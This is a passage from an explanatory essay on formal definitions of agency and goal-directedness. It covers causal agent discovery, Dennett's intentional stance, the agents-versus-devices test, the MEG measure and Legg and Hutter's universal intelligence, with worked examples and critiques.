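The proof centers on an experiment. Suppose an agent makes a decision D, which can be 0 or 1, and D affects the agent's utility U through a chain of other variables. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so that U is 1 exactly when D is 1. A rational agent will then choose 1. If the experimenter reverses the last link, so that U is 1 when D is 0, the agent will switch to 0, and the algorithm draws an arrow. If the experimenter then cuts D off from everything it affects, all decision rules are equally good, and the agent won't switch because it breaks ties consistently. The arrow is therefore terminal, so the algorithm correctly labels D as a decision.

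The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It starts with a system of ideal players and shows that experiments can reveal who they are and what they want. It doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find real agents, because real agents make mistakes. The causal definition counts anything that adapts for the sake of its effects as an agent, so the fourth assumption, that only agents adapt in this way, is less arbitrary than it looks, even though it may seem to assume the answer.

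Weaker conditions are enough to detect a decision if false positives are acceptable. The model must include the utility, or some step on the way to it, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. There must also be interventions that would change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. The 2023 journal version of the paper has a more careful summary than the 2022 version. Its abstract, reprinted as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, qualifies the claim that agents can be discovered with the phrase "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

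### A human and a robot that come out as one agent

An assistance game is an example of what happens when the first assumption fails. In this game, a robot helps a person whose preference it can't observe directly. The person knows the preference and acts on it, and the robot sees those actions. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect one shared utility.

The first algorithm draws the arrows correctly. The second gives the same colour to everything connected by terminal arrows. All four decisions connect to the same utility, so it identifies the human and the robot as one agent.

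This answer makes some sense, since people often treat a team with a common purpose as a single agent. But the game is interesting because one party knows the goal and the other has to work it out, and treating them as one agent hides that difference. It's also a failure for a safety tool, which couldn't detect a robot as a separate agent if the robot completely shared its user's goals. The authors hoped to fix this in later work. One idea was to require that a single agent's decision rules don't depend on one another in a loop, which might separate the human's decisions from the robot's.

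A second example violates the same assumption in a different way. One agent's choice affects only the other agent's utility, so the first agent can benefit only if the other adapts to its decision rule. People who build a reputation for returning favours are in roughly this position. The algorithm fails to detect the first agent and labels its decision and utility as chance variables.

### Thermostats, trained policies and the processes that made them

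A thermostat keeps turning on its heater in a cold room even after someone has modified the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by the causal definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the device would cool the room. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy to get more reward. Developers usually freeze the policy when training ends. Suppose the mouse is such a program, trained with the cheese mostly on the right. If the cheese moves mostly to the left after training, the frozen policy will still go right, and its success rate will fall from 70% to 30%. If the developers retrained it with the cheese on the left, it would learn to go left. The training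 process therefore counts as an agent, but the frozen policy alone generally does not.

The authors admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals something important about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The rule has some odd consequences. A homing torpedo that came together by accident would still chase ships, but it wouldn't adapt if somebody reversed its rudder, and it had no designer who would have built it differently. By the causal definition it isn't an agent, whether or not we consider its history. Many of the philosophers discussed earlier would say that it pursues its target just as an ordinary torpedo does.

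The claim about frozen policies holds only in general, because some can adapt without further training. For example, a program could learn the rule "go wherever the cheese has been most often lately" and then adapt when the cheese is moved. *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that language models can learn some things from the prompt, so a model whose stored numbers never change could read that the heater now cools and act accordingly. Its policy has changed if "policy" means the way the model currently treats heaters, but not if it means the whole fixed mapping from text to actions.

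### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

Ryan Carey raised this problem in the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*. He had written papers on incentives with Tom Everitt, one of its authors. Carey wrote that checking for an agent is simple once someone has sorted the variables into two layers, but that in a physical system someone first has to decide what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representations of the policy's effects. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from representing a desire to save its queen. He suspected that such questions have no objectively right answers, and he thought the definition was better at showing how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

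Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but he pointed out that repetition can supply it. An appendix to the paper describes a program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on which arm it chose in the first round and what that arm paid. If those first-round events are left out, the diagram has an arrow directly from the mechanism that sets the payouts to the second-round policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a single diagram with two layers, in which the algorithm correctly labels the choice of arm as a decision and the reward as a utility.

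Everitt answered the questions about the reflex and the ant with the creation-process rule. People would have evolved different reflexes under different conditions, so he traced the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution", as one can trace a thermostat's behaviour to its designers. He said the same about the ant. Under this rule agency is very common, because natural selection has shaped almost every feature of living things in this way, including the thickness of a bear's fur.

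Everitt also seems to have wanted a narrower category. He proposed the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't. He called these thoughts half-developed, but the idea is closer than the original definition to what most people mean by an agent, and to what Herd meant when he called Auto-GPT an agent.

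Roman Leventov made related criticisms in a comment on *Discovering Agents*. He argued that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if an experimenter can't change it and observes it only through its effects. He also thought some arrows pointed the wrong way, because the mouse learns about the ice and the cheese from what happens to it. The slot-machine example partly answers the second point. In the full diagram, the payouts affect the later policy only through rewards the program actually receives, and the arrow between mechanisms summarises that route.

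Leventov's objection about timing is harder to answer. The two-layer picture works best if policies change slowly, over many rounds, but people can change their policy after a single event, such as reading that the cheese has moved, and other people can anticipate this. The layers are then no longer clearly separate, and Leventov thought it dangerous to assume that they are when reasoning about agents that can reflect on their own behaviour. The objection also applies to language-model agents, which can change course after reading one message.

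### Can anyone run the test?

When the forum user Algon asked how much computation the method would need, Zachary Kenton, the paper's first author, estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he hadn't considered this in detail. The number of pairs of variables grows at roughly that rate, but for each pair the algorithm as written may have to try every combination of settings of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows much faster. Kenton suggested grouping variables if the method needed too much computation. He had no results on this, but expected that grouping would rarely change whether the method finds any agent, though it could change how many it finds and which variables it labels as decisions.

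Everitt valued the test mainly for the concepts it clarifies, and at first called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant". After an objection that the paper repeatedly mentions "empirical data" and "real systems", he conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. Leventov denied that the paper contained any valid method for discovering agents from data.

The test is most realistic for software, as the paper suggests. A developer can rerun a simulation of a mouse thousands of times with different ice, but nobody can do that with a government. A person who knows about the experiment might also behave differently.

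### Is "agent" the right word?

Leventov also objected to the paper's use of the word "agent" and would have preferred "consequentialist". He thought that most readers already have an intuition or a favourite theory about what "agent" means, so they would have to fight that bias throughout the paper and might still misunderstand it. He added that most people think of agents as physical things and may find it very strange that a thermostat and its design process together form an agent.

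The paper partly anticipates this complaint. It says that Ngo's goal-directed systems are agentic in a much stronger sense than its own definition requires, and it describes adaptation as a test for "goal-directed influence". A river's flow influences the height of the sea, but only something that would adapt can be trying to influence it. Described this way, the test is useful even to people who would never call a thermostat and its designers an agent. The dispute over the word matters more when someone applies a conclusion proved about "agents" to everything people ordinarily call an agent.

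### What the definition adds to "flexibly", and what it drops

The causal definition uses "flexibly" to mean that a system changes its means because the old ones no longer lead to its goal. Recovering from a disturbance isn't enough. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when pushed, but if someone drills a hole there, the marble will roll down the side exactly as before and fall out. The definition therefore excludes the marble without needing to specify what counts as an inner representation of a goal.

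Animal psychologists were already using tests of this kind. Dickinson made food unattractive to a rat, which changed the value of the outcome, and he also changed which action produced the food. Under the causal definition, both changes are mechanism interventions. A rat that passes both tests adapts during its own lifetime, so it qualifies as an agent even if adaptation through evolution is not counted.

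The definition also does better than its predecessors with Scheffler's cat, which crouches by a mousehole though no mouse appears. The test is whether the cat would still crouch there if crouching stopped leading to mice in general, so it doesn't matter that no mouse comes out today. The test can also distinguish mice from birds, because an experimenter can vary the supply of each separately. It handles the bowl of cream less well. If the cat can choose between staying by the hole and going to the kitchen, its choice depends on the prospects of both mice and cream, and the algorithm will label both as utilities. Those labels fairly describe what the cat likes, but they don't show what it is crouching there for.

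This definition captures almost nothing about degrees of agency. Suppose the cheese moves to the left and three mice respond differently. One now always goes left and succeeds 70% of the time. Another goes left in 60% of rounds and succeeds 54% of the time. The third goes left in only 1% of rounds and succeeds just over 30% of the time. The first step of the algorithm records only that each mouse changed its decision rule. The theorem can't be used to rank them either, because it assumes perfect rationality, which excludes the second and third mice.

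*Agency from a causal perspective*, which shares several authors with the original paper, makes agency a matter of degree again by measuring adaptation in four ways. Speed is how quickly a system responds to a change, and effectiveness is how much the response improves its performance. Robustness is the range of environmental changes it can cope with, and retargetability is the range of new goals it can take on. One measure of performance is regret, the gap between what a system achieves and the best it could have done, which is 0, 16 and nearly 40 percentage points for the three mice. Speed also helps explain Everitt's "proper agents". A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. On this account, the difference between a person and a reflex could be largely one of timescale.

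Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also turn the causal definition into a scale. To have what they call "functional agency", a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The adaptation must maintain or improve performance, a condition the original test doesn't include. They distinguish a language model, which adjusts to the conversation without changing its weights, from a robotic gripper that updates its policy after failed grasps and from a person who can abandon a strategy altogether. The thermostat doesn't adapt. Like Herd, they don't require a system to choose its own goals.

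The definition also leaves out persistence. Herd's word "pursue" suggests keeping at something, but the mouse makes only one move per round, and the experimenter compares its settled habits before and after a change. A system could adapt to every such change and still give up halfway through a long task. The closest substitute in *Agency from a causal perspective* is coherence, which we can assess by comparing the goals behind a system's different decisions, based on which changes each decision responds to. Governments can pursue a building project for decades, whereas Auto-GPT soon veered off course, and the explainer adds that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring greater coherence. A library agent that drifted from Sunday opening hours to the history of the buildings could adapt sensibly at every step while serving a different goal each time.

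## Agents as systems best predicted by a goal

To apply the causal definition, an experimenter changes the effects of a system's actions and watches whether the system adapts. Other definitions start from how the system behaves without such changes. Under these definitions, a system is an agent if assuming it has a goal is a good way to predict what it will do. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and two groups of AI researchers have formalized it mathematically.

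### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three strategies for predicting it, which he called stances.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, someone could predict its next chess move by tracing the electricity through every circuit, but in practice this would be far too much work. People mostly take this stance towards a computer when something is wrong with it. For example, they can predict that an unplugged machine won't reply without knowing any chess.

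Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended. A programmer can predict the computer's move by following the program's instructions. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock, towards which most people take this stance. They can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, they can no longer assume it will work as designed and have to go back to predicting its behaviour from physics.

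Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and desires. For example, a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another will predictably go to the cheese. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent did best by asking what the strongest move would be. This seldom identifies a single move, but Dennett estimated that it cuts a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. The predictor starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as it makes mistakes.

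Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. He raised a possible counterexample, the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could explain why it stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replied that these beliefs and desires add nothing, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and he had chosen the beliefs to fit. For people, animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance gives predictions that nobody could get in any other practical way.

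This answer seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict people particle by particle, and so wouldn't need to attribute beliefs and desires to them. Dennett replied that the Martians still wouldn't see what different ways of doing the same thing have in common. A stockbroker, for example, could order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers or voice, all with the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

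In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made this more precise with a grid of 900 black and white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes far fewer. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Several descriptions may be about equally good. For example, two people could interpret someone's beliefs differently, each predicting correctly in some cases where the other fails, and there might be no fact about which is right.

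A thermostat only just qualifies under Dennett's view. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett contrasts it with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, depending on what it senses. These movements may have no physiological feature in common that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour, but they all lead to food. This suggests that flexibility matters to the intentional stance because a goal summarises behaviour more usefully when the means are more varied.

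Users take the intentional stance towards an agentised language model when they expect it to look for a newer timetable after finding an old one. Predicting this by tracing the calculations inside the model would take too long. But when Auto-GPT got stuck in a loop, users would have predicted its behaviour better by expecting it to repeat itself than by considering its goal.

### Comparing an agent with a device

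*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares two explanations of a system, either as a device that maps inputs directly to outputs or as an agent that chooses outputs to serve a goal. The calculation uses a record of the system's inputs and outputs and a model of its environment to give the probability that the system is an agent.

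Their test system was a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so each run was an invented piece of behaviour to classify. The calculation works as follows:

1. Model the triangle as a device. Its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead: a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons. There are 24 such situations and about 280 trillion rules that assign one of the four moves to each. The device model combines these rules, allows for random errors, and learns from what the triangle did earlier in the same situation.
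2. Model the triangle as an agent. For each balloon, work out the best moves from every square. Assume that the triangle makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since nobody knows ε or which balloon is the target, average over all values of ε and all four balloons.
3. Calculate the probability that each model gives to the moves the triangle actually made. Call these M_device and M_agent.
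4. Apply Bayes' rule, treating the two explanations as equally likely at the start:

P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The agent model predicts the triangle's route very well when the triangle travels efficiently. Suppose a route takes 20 moves and each step has exactly one best move. Pure guessing would give that route a probability of about one in a trillion. The agent model for the balloon the triangle is heading for gives it a probability of 1 in 21, and averaging over the four balloons gives at least 1 in 84.

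Because most of these probabilities are tiny, Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the negative log likelihood of its moves is 18.16 under the device model and 11.31 under the agent model. The difference is 6.85, so the moves are e^6.85 (about 940) times as probable under the agent model. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−6.85), or about 0.999.

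| What the triangle does | Negative log likelihood as a device | Negative log likelihood as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Takes a long detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 1 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Almost 0 |
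| Changes target partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

On the detour, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The triangle still counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all is good evidence that the triangle was aiming for it.

The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the moves of the triangle that follows walls without reference to a goal, even though the triangle may look as if it wants to avoid them. The comparison with the agent model isn't quite fair, though, because that model includes only the four balloons as possible goals, not avoiding walls.

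In the run with a change of target, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An agent model that assumes a single goal throughout has a negative log likelihood of 92.14, which is worse than the device model's 64.49. An agent model in which the goal may change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) does much better, at 30.30. Whether the triangle looks like an agent or a device therefore depends on whether the observer expects agents to change their goals.

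Neither model predicts random moves well. Giving each move a probability of one quarter would have produced a negative log likelihood of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either model's score. The test has only two categories, so the 92% probability that the random triangle is a device means only that the device model did less badly than the other model.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that includes every device a computer program could describe. A program of length ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. But one of these programs could contain a general-purpose planner, which takes any goal and works out the best actions. Anything an agent does could then also be described as the behaviour of a device, by adding the fixed length of the planner to the program. Observed behaviour could therefore never favour the agent explanation by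 more than that fixed amount.

One remedy is to penalise programs that take a long time to run, which penalises a device for planning. But the agent model's planning isn't penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call their definition relative because whether something counts as an agent depends on choices like these, which represent the observer's background knowledge and ability to use each kind of explanation.

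This test and the causal definition can disagree about the same system. The Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think the intentional stance suits it very well, because "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of the network's numbers. A network that no longer learns is an agent under the causal definition only if its training is included. A thermostat is a borderline case by the simplicity test, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The causal definition excludes it unless its designers are included.

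### Scoring goal-directedness

A probability of 0.999 means that the agent explanation is almost certainly the better of the two, not that the triangle is 99.9% agentic. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). By its definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function.

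The calculation for a known utility function has four steps:

1. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst possible to the best.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it. "Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
3. From the resulting set, choose the policy that best predicts what the system actually does.
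4. Take the average log probability that this policy gives to the system's choices, and subtract what random guessing would have achieved.

For a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[log π′(a | o) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the system's own policy, π′ is a policy from step 2, and E_π is the average over what the system observes and does. If the system makes several decisions, their terms are added together.

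Suppose a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right and heads for it 80% of the time. There is no ice, so the mouse always moves in the direction it chooses. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the policies from step 2, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β, the rationality parameter, is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as β increases, it pursues the goal more reliably.

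The probability of heading for the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. The policy with this β predicts the mouse best. It gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while a coin toss gives them ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

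MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, does not change their measure, MEG. This matters because utility has no natural unit. They adapted MEG from an older method for inferring goals from behaviour, which lacks this property. Under that method, doubling the utilities for a mouse that always gets the cheese would improve the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed.

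The score is also bounded between 0 and the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options in each decision. A system reaches the upper bound if there is only one best policy and it follows that policy. The maximum is therefore 0.69 for one two-way decision and 6.9 for ten. It grows with the number of decisions because a longer series of good choices is less likely to be luck, but this makes scores from tasks of different sizes hard to compare.

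Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal that its decisions can't affect. Every policy then does equally well, so the most random policy in step 2 chooses purely at random and predicts the system's decisions no better than guessing.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the policies in step 2 include ones that do worse than chance. This makes some sense, since a mouse needs to know where the cheese is to avoid it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

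The sign matters for the three mice in the previous section, which had to respond when the cheese moved mostly to the left. The mouse that always went left scores 0.69, and the one that went left 60% of the time scores 0.02. The third mouse went left only 1% of the time and had hardly adapted, but without the minus sign it would score 0.64. With the sign it scores −0.64, and the measure ranks the mice sensibly, which the causal definition could not do.

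When the goal is unknown, researchers can test a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. For example, they might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. If the only outcomes are getting cheese or not getting it, there are effectively three possibilities: the system wants cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

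MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The system has to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As expected, the scores fell when they made the system's policy more random. The score for the known goal was 2.4 when 10% of moves were random and 0.04 when 60% were.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. An optimal policy's score for the known goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when the algorithm chose the goal itself, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal the researchers had given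 it.

### Luck and very simple choices

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues made two objections to the agents-and-devices test. One is that it considers only what a system actually does, so it might count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident, like the rock that happens to fit the pipe. The rock is a weak example, because "it stays where it is" is at least as simple as any goal one could give it. The objection is stronger for complicated behaviour. Suppose two mice take the same perfect route through a maze. One would go wherever the cheese was, while the other has memorised the turns. If the cheese never moves, they behave identically, and no test that uses only their actual behaviour can tell them apart.

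MEG has this problem too. MacDermott and colleagues call it the main drawback of their measure and suggest that calculating MEG on behaviour observed after interventions might fix it, but they left this for later work. In the mouse example, an experimenter could intervene by moving the cheese, and would soon see which mouse had memorised the route.

The other objection is that some choices are too simple for a goal to help describe them. If a system only chooses between left and right, its policy already has a very short description, and a goal can't make it much shorter. "It moves towards the smell of cheese" and "it wants cheese" may predict the mouse's choices equally well, no matter how many rounds one watches.

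MEG can still give such a mouse the maximum score because it compares the goal with random guessing rather than with a simple rule. The drawback is that reflexes can also get the maximum score. For example, a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one follows the best policy for keeping the temperature near its setting. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system's success isn't luck, but it doesn't show that the system is more than a simple device.

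### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, devised several variations on the mouse example that are awkward for the definition. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without further conditions, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

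The formula doesn't give that result. The mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, so its score is 0, the same as for chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but add that 0 is also the highest score available to any behaviour in that grid, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, because a hungry mouse and an indifferent one would both score 0. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a system may have a goal even when the evidence for it is missing.

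Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone, which can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the causal-influence property may deal with this case. The upper bound deals with it too, because a stone has only one option and so can't score more than ln 1, which is 0.

They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the verdict here depends on how one models the situation, since the mouse's choices still affect its route. But the score depends only on expected utility, so if every route ends with the same utility, all policies do equally well and the score is 0, even if the model includes the different routes.

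### Which goal is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It may or may not still want the cheese if it could only eat it later. One can add such details to a goal indefinitely, and many of the resulting goals will fit the same behaviour.

Some experiments can narrow down the possible goals. Putting cheese on one side and bread on the other would help to distinguish a taste for cheese from ordinary hunger. But goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test will get the same score. This is a practical problem even in a small simulation like CliffWorld, where the algorithm found a narrower goal that fitted better than the intended one.

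If researchers could credit a system with the goal of doing exactly what it does, any policy without randomness would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers measure goals over outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. For the library agent, researchers could instead use the contents of the saved file. They would also have to include the user's instruction in the measurement, because whether a list of Saturday hours is a success depends on what the user asked for.

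The measure also doesn't reliably separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through certain intermediate steps, the system scores at least as high for those steps as for the outcome. In the ice example, the mouse would seem at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese, though the causal test identified only the cheese as what it wanted. The theorem is useful in practice, however, because a system working towards an outcome next week should already seem goal-directed towards tomorrow's intermediate steps, so researchers needn't wait a week for evidence.

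Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter, because systems with the same goal may have very different internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about goals in general, because the tasks involved sorting points into groups. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that the failure may be due to the kind of program they used, though they tried two kinds. MacDermott and colleagues are more hopeful about looking inside systems in the long run but think that behavioural methods are more practical for now.

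### Two mice after the same cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures assume a single agent. In their example, two mice can smell the cheese, see each other's decisions, and move at the same time. Each decision affects the other, so the diagram contains a loop, and the standard calculation no longer works. The example is slightly odd, since neither mouse can see the other's choice before they both move. If each sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears.

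The example still reflects a real difficulty, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. To choose the best response, the other mouse has to know its rival's strategy, which may depend on what the rival expects. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

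A researcher could simplify the problem by treating the second mouse's current policy as part of the first mouse's environment. MEG would then measure how well a goal predicts the first mouse's behaviour when the second mouse follows that policy. The score might change if that policy changed, so it would be weak evidence of how the first mouse behaves in general.

Despite their criticisms, Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many interacting agents. Their conclusion is closer to Dennett's view than it first appears. He also thought that rival interpretations of one system could be equally good, but he regarded the success of each as a matter of fact. Similarly, once a researcher has chosen the variables, the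 environment and the possible goals, the MEG score is as objective as any other calculation.

### What becomes of "goal" and "flexibly"

In both definitions, a goal is something an observer proposes to predict a system's behaviour. The system doesn't need to store it, and nobody needs to have intended it. This is close to the sense of a goal as a state that behaviour tends towards, but here the goal must also improve the predictions. The sentence a user types into an agentised language model is only one candidate for its goal. If "collect facts about libraries" predicts the library agent's searches better than "list the branches that open on Sundays", it is the better candidate.

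Flexibility counts only indirectly. If a system reaches the same place by many different routes, a goal will usually predict it better than a short list of reactions will, as with Bennett's animal. This favours systems that find new methods, but only if the record includes occasions when they needed to. Otherwise, a system that would fail as soon as its usual method stopped working can score as well as one that would find another. Likewise, the wind in CliffWorld tests recovery from disturbances to some extent, but the score doesn't show how the system would cope with a disturbance that never occurred there.

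Accepting new goals can even make a system look less like an agent. In the agents-and-devices test, each change of goal makes the agent explanation less probable, so a triangle that kept changing its target would eventually look more like a device than an agent. An agentised language model that gets a new instruction every few minutes could also look like a device, unless the observer's model of it includes the instructions.

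## Agents as systems that succeed across many environments and goals

Some researchers measure flexibility directly, by how many environments a system succeeds in or how many goals it can achieve. They focus on two of the four abilities that "flexibly" can mean: coping with unfamiliar settings and taking on new goals.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine, however unlike a human it was. They started from experts' informal definitions and reduced them to an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics:

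Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could describe, as long as the total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
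- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).

Goals enter the formula through the rewards. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining a goal in words doesn't work well with some intelligent agents, such as dogs. Legg and Hutter therefore have the environment send the agent a numerical reward, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get reward, but getting it may require winning a game or solving a puzzle. Changing the goal means changing the environment, so a single sum over environments covers both unfamiliar settings and new goals.

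The formula needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot be weighted equally. The weights also favour agents that expect simple patterns to continue. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the sensible answer, but the questioner shoots anyone who gives it on that round. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might answer "no" and survive. Because a single success can be luck, the formula adds up results from many environments, and sensible choices usually succeed in the simple ones.

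A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The specialist only plays chess. The generalist keeps a table of which rewards followed its recent actions and usually repeats what worked. (A real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits.)

| What earns reward | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the left-hand lever | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
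| Alternating between two levers | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Winning at chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The generalist scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.325, and the specialist scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learning program, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

The formula only ranks systems that someone has already decided to treat as agents. It can't separate agents from other things, because any rule for choosing actions counts as a policy, including choosing at random. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

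### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But that number can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

Suppose a new machine has chess built in. The one-bit program "0" describes chess, and every other program is an old program with a "1" in front. The weight of chess becomes 1/2, and the other two weights become 1/8 and 1/16. The generalist now scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/16 = 0.1625, while the specialist scores 0.5.

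In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any policy a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops all reward once an agent departs from that policy.

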